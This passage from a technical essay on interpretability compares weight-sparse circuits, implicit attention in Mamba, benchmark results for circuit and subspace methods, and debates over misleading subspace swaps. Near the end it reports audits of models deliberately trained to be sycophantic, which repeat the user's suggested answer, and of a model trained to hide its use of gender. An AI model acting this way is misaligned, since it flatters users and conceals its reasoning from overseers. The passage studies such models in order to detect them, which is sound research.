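1. The first feed-forward layer marks every opening quotation mark in one channel. In another, it writes a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 builds its keys from the first channel, so later positions attend to the opening mark.
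3. The same head builds its values from the second channel, so it copies the type of mark.
4. The copied number raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

An attention map would show only that the head attends to the opening mark. The wiring also shows why the head attends there and what it copies. Kamath and colleagues needed trained dictionaries to find this out in an ordinary model.

In a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, one head spreads attention almost evenly over the whole text. Its value vectors mark opening brackets, so its output is the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A later head checks whether that share is high enough to call for two closing brackets. The first head's job is easy to describe, even though its attention map would look like noise and an entropy measure such as Diederich's would rate it as unreadable.

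The description also predicts mistakes. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should get the nesting wrong in long lists. The intact model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors, as the circuit implied.

Gao and colleagues found that a circuit did its task with the rest of the model held at average values, and that deleting only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance. They call this an imperfect test of faithfulness. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results but reported evidence that the circuits don't match what the full model computes. The search rewards a circuit for being small and getting the answer right, so it can find a shortcut that works when the rest of the model is held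 fixed, even if the intact model also uses other parts to reach the answer.

The circuits explain behaviour on a narrow task, and a neuron may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore studied single weights across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as that the current word is "import" or "from". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead should recover little.

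In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed on text not used to write the rules, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. The two models learned from different data, so a fairer comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on the same simple stories, where 9.6% of the sparse model's sampled weights passed and 1.5% of the dense model's. Even so, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The sampled weights came from feed-forward layers, so the percentages don't show whether the attention heads are readable.

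Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips are poor at multiplying matrices with scattered zeros. The researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. In an online post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

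They have also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges", which translate each model's internal vectors into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they offer a way to avoid the cost.

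### The attention matrix inside a state-space model

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention weights. They read a text in order and update a state of fixed size at each token. Writing out what the state contains produces similar weights, however, so the question of how to interpret them remains.

*Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) does this for Mamba-2. In a slightly simplified version, the state $S_t$ and output $y_t$ at token $t$ are

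$$S_t=\gamma_t S_{t-1}+\Delta_t\,x_t b_t^{\mathsf T},\qquad y_t=S_t c_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $\gamma_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state survives, $\Delta_t$ and $b_t$ set how the model writes the new token into the state, and $c_t$ sets what it reads out. The model computes all of these settings from the text. Now replace $S_{t-1}$ with its own formula, then $S_{t-2}$, and so on back to the beginning:

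$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}\tilde a_{tj}\,x_j,\qquad \tilde a_{tj}=\Delta_j\,(b_j\cdot c_t)\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}\gamma_k .$$

The output is a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens, as in attention. The vector $c_t$ acts as a query and $b_j$ as a key, and the product of the $\gamma$s reduces the weight of older tokens.

Suppose the state is a single number and a text has three tokens, written with strengths $\Delta_j b_j$ of 1, 0.2 and 0.5. The second token keeps 0.9 of the state and the third keeps 0.5. If the third token reads the state with $c_3=2$, the implicit weights are

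$$1\times0.9\times0.5\times2=0.9,\qquad 0.2\times0.5\times2=0.2,\qquad 0.5\times2=1 .$$

They add up to 2.1 rather than 1 because no softmax normalizes them, and they would be negative wherever $b_j$ and $c_t$ pointed in opposing directions.

Mamba also has far more of these tables than a transformer. According to *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), Mamba processes each of its channels separately, and a small Mamba vision model has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer layer has 3 heads. If each channel's state holds 16 numbers, a common size, and each number gets its own table, a layer has 6,144 tables. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the calculation to gates, short convolutions and other parts of the layer, and claims that the result can support new ways to explain models without attention.

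The problems of short vectors and blended information apply to these implicit weights too. Zhang's Grassmann layer doesn't unroll in this way, but most recurrent replacements for attention hide the table of weights without solving the problem of interpreting it.

### Scale, cost and evidence

| Design | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Main evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention added after training | 7 billion parameters | Perplexity about 4% higher | Fewer heads and links account for the answers |
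| AILA at full locality | 23 million parameters | Perplexity 83% higher | Lower entropy, more attention to chosen positions |
| Dual-Stream with Kronecker mixing | 29 million parameters | Perplexity about 6% higher, plus the cost of splitting the stream | Removal of each stream, sharpened attention |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Removal of the circuit or of everything else, correct predictions of new mistakes |

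Closing attention links after training is the only one of these methods with results on a model of practical size, and it takes little compute. But it doesn't untangle the feed-forward networks, and counting the remaining parts is an indirect measure of whether anyone understands them. Weight-sparse models come closest to a full explanation. Researchers correctly predicted that one such model would fail on long lists, which is a harder test than any of the other designs has passed. But the three circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Drori's objection also applies to the pruning method they used.

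## Testing heads, features and subspaces side by side

Designers of readable models don't agree on how to measure readability. Diederich used the entropy of attention, and Gao and colleagues used the size of a circuit. People who prefer attention weights and people who prefer geometry have the same difficulty, because "easier to inspect" can mean that a description is shorter, that it better predicts what an intervention will do, or that a person or an AI investigator can find it with less work.

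A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A one-dimensional subspace is a short description in that an experimenter can test it by changing one number. But in GPT-2 small, its direction is a list of 768 numbers, and knowing them doesn't show what the direction stands for. A head is easy to name by its layer and number, but it may do several jobs, as Luger and colleagues found. Counting heads, or the planes in a Grassmann layer, therefore doesn't show which is easier to inspect.

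Prediction is the easiest standard to apply fairly, because experimenters can make the same kind of intervention whatever the method.

### Finding the connections that matter

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) because researchers had usually tested new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing. One track compares methods for finding the components and connections a model needs for a task, and the other compares methods for finding a particular concept inside an internal vector.

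In the circuit track, experimenters keep a chosen set of connections and replace everything else with its values from a second prompt, which calls for a different answer. Let $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. The circuit $C$ then gets the score

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the whole model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.5, the fully replaced model favours "John" by 3.5, and the circuit favours "Mary" by 2.8. The score is $6.3/7=0.9$. Mueller and colleagues average the gap between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A method scores well only if small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, so this measure combines prediction with length of description.

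Drori's objection to weight-sparse circuits applies here too, since a circuit can reproduce the right answers without matching what the full model does. Models with known internal programs allow a stricter test. Tracr, which iter.ca's *weight oracles notes* describe briefly, compiles a program into a model's weights. InterpBench offers models with predesigned circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They measured how often a method ranked a real connection above a false one, so random guessing should score about 0.5.

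| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, names task (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B, names task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Similarity between vectors | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Patching connections one at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient estimate in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

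The similarity method is the closest to a purely geometric reading. It keeps a connection if one component's output vector resembles the next component's input, and requires no intervention. It did reasonably well on the known circuit but worse than random on Llama.

Patching connections one at a time did best on GPT-2 and worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The scores don't contradict each other, since they come from different models, but they are a reason to test methods on known programs as well as on natural models. However, people can only design circuits for fairly simple tasks.

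### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole vector swaps everything it contains. Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace that holds a single concept, so that experimenters can swap the concept and leave the rest. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with addition:

1. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a small program. To add 17 and 25, the program adds 7 and 5, stores a carry of 1, and includes the carry when it adds the tens.
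2. The researcher chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions. The search starts with random perpendicular directions, which form the rows of a matrix $V$. Choosing $V$ amounts to rotating the coordinate system so that a few of its axes span the subspace.
3. The model runs on "17+25=" and on "30+47=", which needs no carry. Call the two internal vectors $h_b$ and $h_c$. The experimenter replaces the part of $h_b$ that lies in the subspace with the matching part of $h_c$:

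$$h'=h_b+(h_c-h_b)V^{\mathsf T}V .$$

4. The hypothesis predicts the result. With the carry set to 0, the program answers 32 instead of 42.
5. The search adjusts $V$ by gradient descent, over many pairs of sums, to bring the model's answers closer to the program's.
6. The researcher fixes $V$ and tries new pairs. The share of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A structural probe also learns a matrix, but from annotated sentences and without changing the model's vectors. The method here changes those vectors and uses the effect on the output to train its matrix.

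The benchmark compares learned subspaces with two kinds of ready-made parts: the individual numbers in a vector, called units, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary trained without reference to the task. For both, a mask learned from examples selects which parts to swap.

A swap can separate the position of a multiple-choice answer from its letter. Suppose the original question has options A to D, and another question has options W to Z, with the second option, X, correct. Swapping in the position of the other question's answer should make the model say "B", the second option in the original question. Swapping in the letter should make it say "X".

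The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Concept and model | Learned subspace | Selected units | Selected sparse features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer letter, Gemma 2 2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
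| Carry in addition, Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Learned subspaces usually did best on average, and sparse features did no better than plain units. But in the best layer, swapping the whole vector transferred the answer letter every time, so high accuracy there doesn't show that a method has isolated anything. The answer's position is a better test, because the swap has to transfer the position without the letter.

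The learned subspaces also had an advantage because the search built them for the concept, using labelled examples and a hypothesis that the researchers supplied, while the other methods could only choose among existing parts. The results support using learned subspaces to predict the effects of interventions when researchers already know what to look for, but they don't show that subspaces are a more efficient way to discover an unknown mechanism.

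The carry results were at chance for Gemma and weak for Llama. The models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form that no flat subspace captures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark's concept track improved substantially by using nonlinear transformations. But a flexible transformation can more easily compute the concept itself, much as a powerful probe can memorise labels. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the accuracy measure also assumes that different concepts occupy separate activations, which may not be true in real networks.

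### Whole heads against parts of heads

The benchmark also directly compares heads with subspaces. Earlier research on the names task had found four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small that steer the model away from the repeated name. Their outputs carry one signal for which name was repeated and another for whether it came first or second. Mueller and colleagues first assigned each signal to whole heads, and the best split gave three heads to position and one to the name. They then looked for each signal in a learned subspace of the heads' outputs.

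They scored each assignment by how well a simple formula predicted the logit difference after a swap. Using subspaces instead of whole heads reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. In logits, the typical error fell from about 1.57 to 1.48 for position and from about 1.68 to 1.44 for the name. Whole heads separate the signals to some extent, and subspaces separate them somewhat better. The errors are large in both cases, given that the model favours the right name by about 3.5 logits on average (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

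### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues warn that swapping a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the model never uses that subspace. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its internal vector is $(x,0,x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output. The second could, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

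Suppose the input is 1 and the replacement values come from a run with an input of 5. Swapping the third number gives an output of 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second axes instead changes the vector from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\times2+1=5$. This also matches the prediction, although the third number hasn't changed. The two runs differ in the first number, which has no effect on the output, and the swap turns part of that difference into a change in the second number, which is normally zero.

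They found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, once in a feed-forward layer that earlier researchers had found unimportant for this task and once in the residual stream. A drop of more than 100% in the table means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the correct one.

| What the researchers swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
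|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction calculated from attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Swapping one direction inside the feed-forward layer nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, even though swapping the whole layer didn't weaken it. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores. The matrix ignores at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions, so a search can easily include them. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, so the objection applies to particular subspaces,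 not the whole method.

The last row combines attention and geometry. Makelov and colleagues knew which later heads copy the name, and calculated the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. That direction flipped 45.1% of the model's answers, although it was calculated without any training on them. The learned direction flipped more, even more than swapping the whole residual stream did, but it was optimised for its effect on the output, so its larger effect doesn't make it a more faithful description.

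### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that a correct explanation could fail the test. In the tiny network, the third axis obviously carries the signal, but part of that direction has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this remaining direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

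However, this calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. Rescaling $(0,0.4,0.2)$ to that length gives an output of 5, so the third axis passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with one output, removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works.

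The reply's stronger point is that the choice of axes in the tiny network is arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues agree that a rotation would turn the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal, but they answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the distinction between the two directions has more meaning there.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find any structure. They add that a percentage drop in the logit difference can look impressive when nothing important has changed. For example, the logit difference halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The actual case is far from that example, because an average preference of 3.5 logits means odds of about 33 to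 1, and a 46.7% drop would leave them at about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with such an effect would change the answer.

Wu and colleagues' own results show why partial effects matter. In layer 8 of GPT-2, a learned direction in the combined attention output reached about 48% accuracy. A direction in any single head's output scored 0%, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. They conclude that the heads share the information. A head that supplies a fifth of the signal could score 0%, just like one that supplies none, so that score doesn't prove that a single head's attention map is irrelevant.

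They also object to Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment, which learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may simply mean "return the other answer". Training on many examples and testing on new ones avoids this problem, whichever side is right about the name.

### What people and AI investigators gain

None of these scores measures how much a person learns. Pruthi and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a test with three students. The attention maps led the students to the wrong answer about the model trained to hide its use of gender.

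Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Explanations*, argue that explanations need linguistic interpretation as well as technical faithfulness. They examined "attention maps" for 1,000 French articles that a classifier had sorted into news and opinion. Despite their name, these maps show relevance scores traced back from the output, not attention weights. They highlighted reported speech and references to time in news, and evaluative adjectives, expressive punctuation and first-person pronouns in opinion pieces. These patterns make sense to a specialist, which is evidence that the maps are plausible. To measure what readers gain from the maps, researchers would also have them predict the classifier's behaviour with and without the maps.

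*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) measured how much attention patterns help an AI investigator. Kundu trained three pairs of small Gemma models. One model in each pair gave correct answers where it could, and the other was sycophantic, repeating whatever answer the user suggested. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had to identify the sycophantic ones. It had the models' weights in every run, and in half of the runs it could also request attention patterns, up to 15 times, on texts it wrote. It never saw the models' answers or internal vectors.

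| | Weights only | Weights and attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Average confidence | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Named heads that passed the attention test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Claude's score was already perfect without attention patterns, but they made it more confident and led it to different heads. It made only two to four requests per run. In the last row, a head passed only if it attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Claude had only the weights, it named heads for what they copy, which a test of attention can't confirm, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Kundu didn't remove any of the heads to find out which ones mattered.

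The gain from attention patterns may be larger for a different investigator. In the study Kundu was replicating, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts from weights alone and succeeded on all three pairs when it also had attention patterns. The models and some of the information available differed, so the studies don't show which investigator is better. Neither result shows what Claude or Astra could do with attention patterns and no weights, or with a tool for reading subspaces in place of attention patterns.

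### A fair trial of attention and geometry

A fair trial would have to separate geometry as a way to read a model from geometry as a way to build one. It could use a transformer and a Grassmann model, and have investigators study each of them through its own parts and through learned subspaces. If subspaces worked equally well in both models, the new architecture would add nothing to readability. The trial could run as follows:

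1. **Match the models.** Train both on the same text, with settings tuned separately for each, and compare versions with the same perplexity. A reproduction found a gap of at least 45% at one size, so the transformer would probably have to be smaller. The models should also be equally good at the test tasks, with the relevant words close enough together for the Grassmann layers to reach them.
2. **Use known mechanisms.** A program compiled into a transformer won't run in a Grassmann model. Designers could instead train both models so that swapping a stated variable changes the answer as the same program predicts. Because such training may make a model unusually tidy, the trial should include ordinary models too.
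3. **Give investigators equal budgets.** Each team should get the same hours, model runs and labelled examples, and AI investigators should get the same number of tokens. The budget must cover the training of subspaces or feature dictionaries, and the time spent thinking of a hypothesis.
4. **Collect predictions first.** Investigators should write down what each intervention will do, and how sure they are, before anyone runs it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit can improve a benchmark through search instead of understanding. Predictions on new prompts make that less likely to pass for an explanation.
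5. **Include interventions that should fail.** Random directions, disconnected directions and untrained models would expose investigators who expect an effect everywhere. Experimenters should also check that the changed vectors stay close to ones the model produces naturally.
6. **Report the results separately.** Description length, accuracy of the predictions and hours of work shouldn't go into a single score, since a reader may care about only one of them.

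The trial would also need many models. With three pairs, as in Kundu's experiment, someone guessing once per pair would get all three right one time in eight. With ten pairs, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

None of the comparisons above meets these conditions. Mueller and colleagues used fixed tasks and interventions, but only on transformers. Zhang's experiments and their reproduction compared attention with Grassmann layers, but measured how well the models predicted text and classified sentences, not how well anyone understood the models. Kundu set the grading rules in advance and tested an investigator with and without attention patterns, but did not test a geometric tool.
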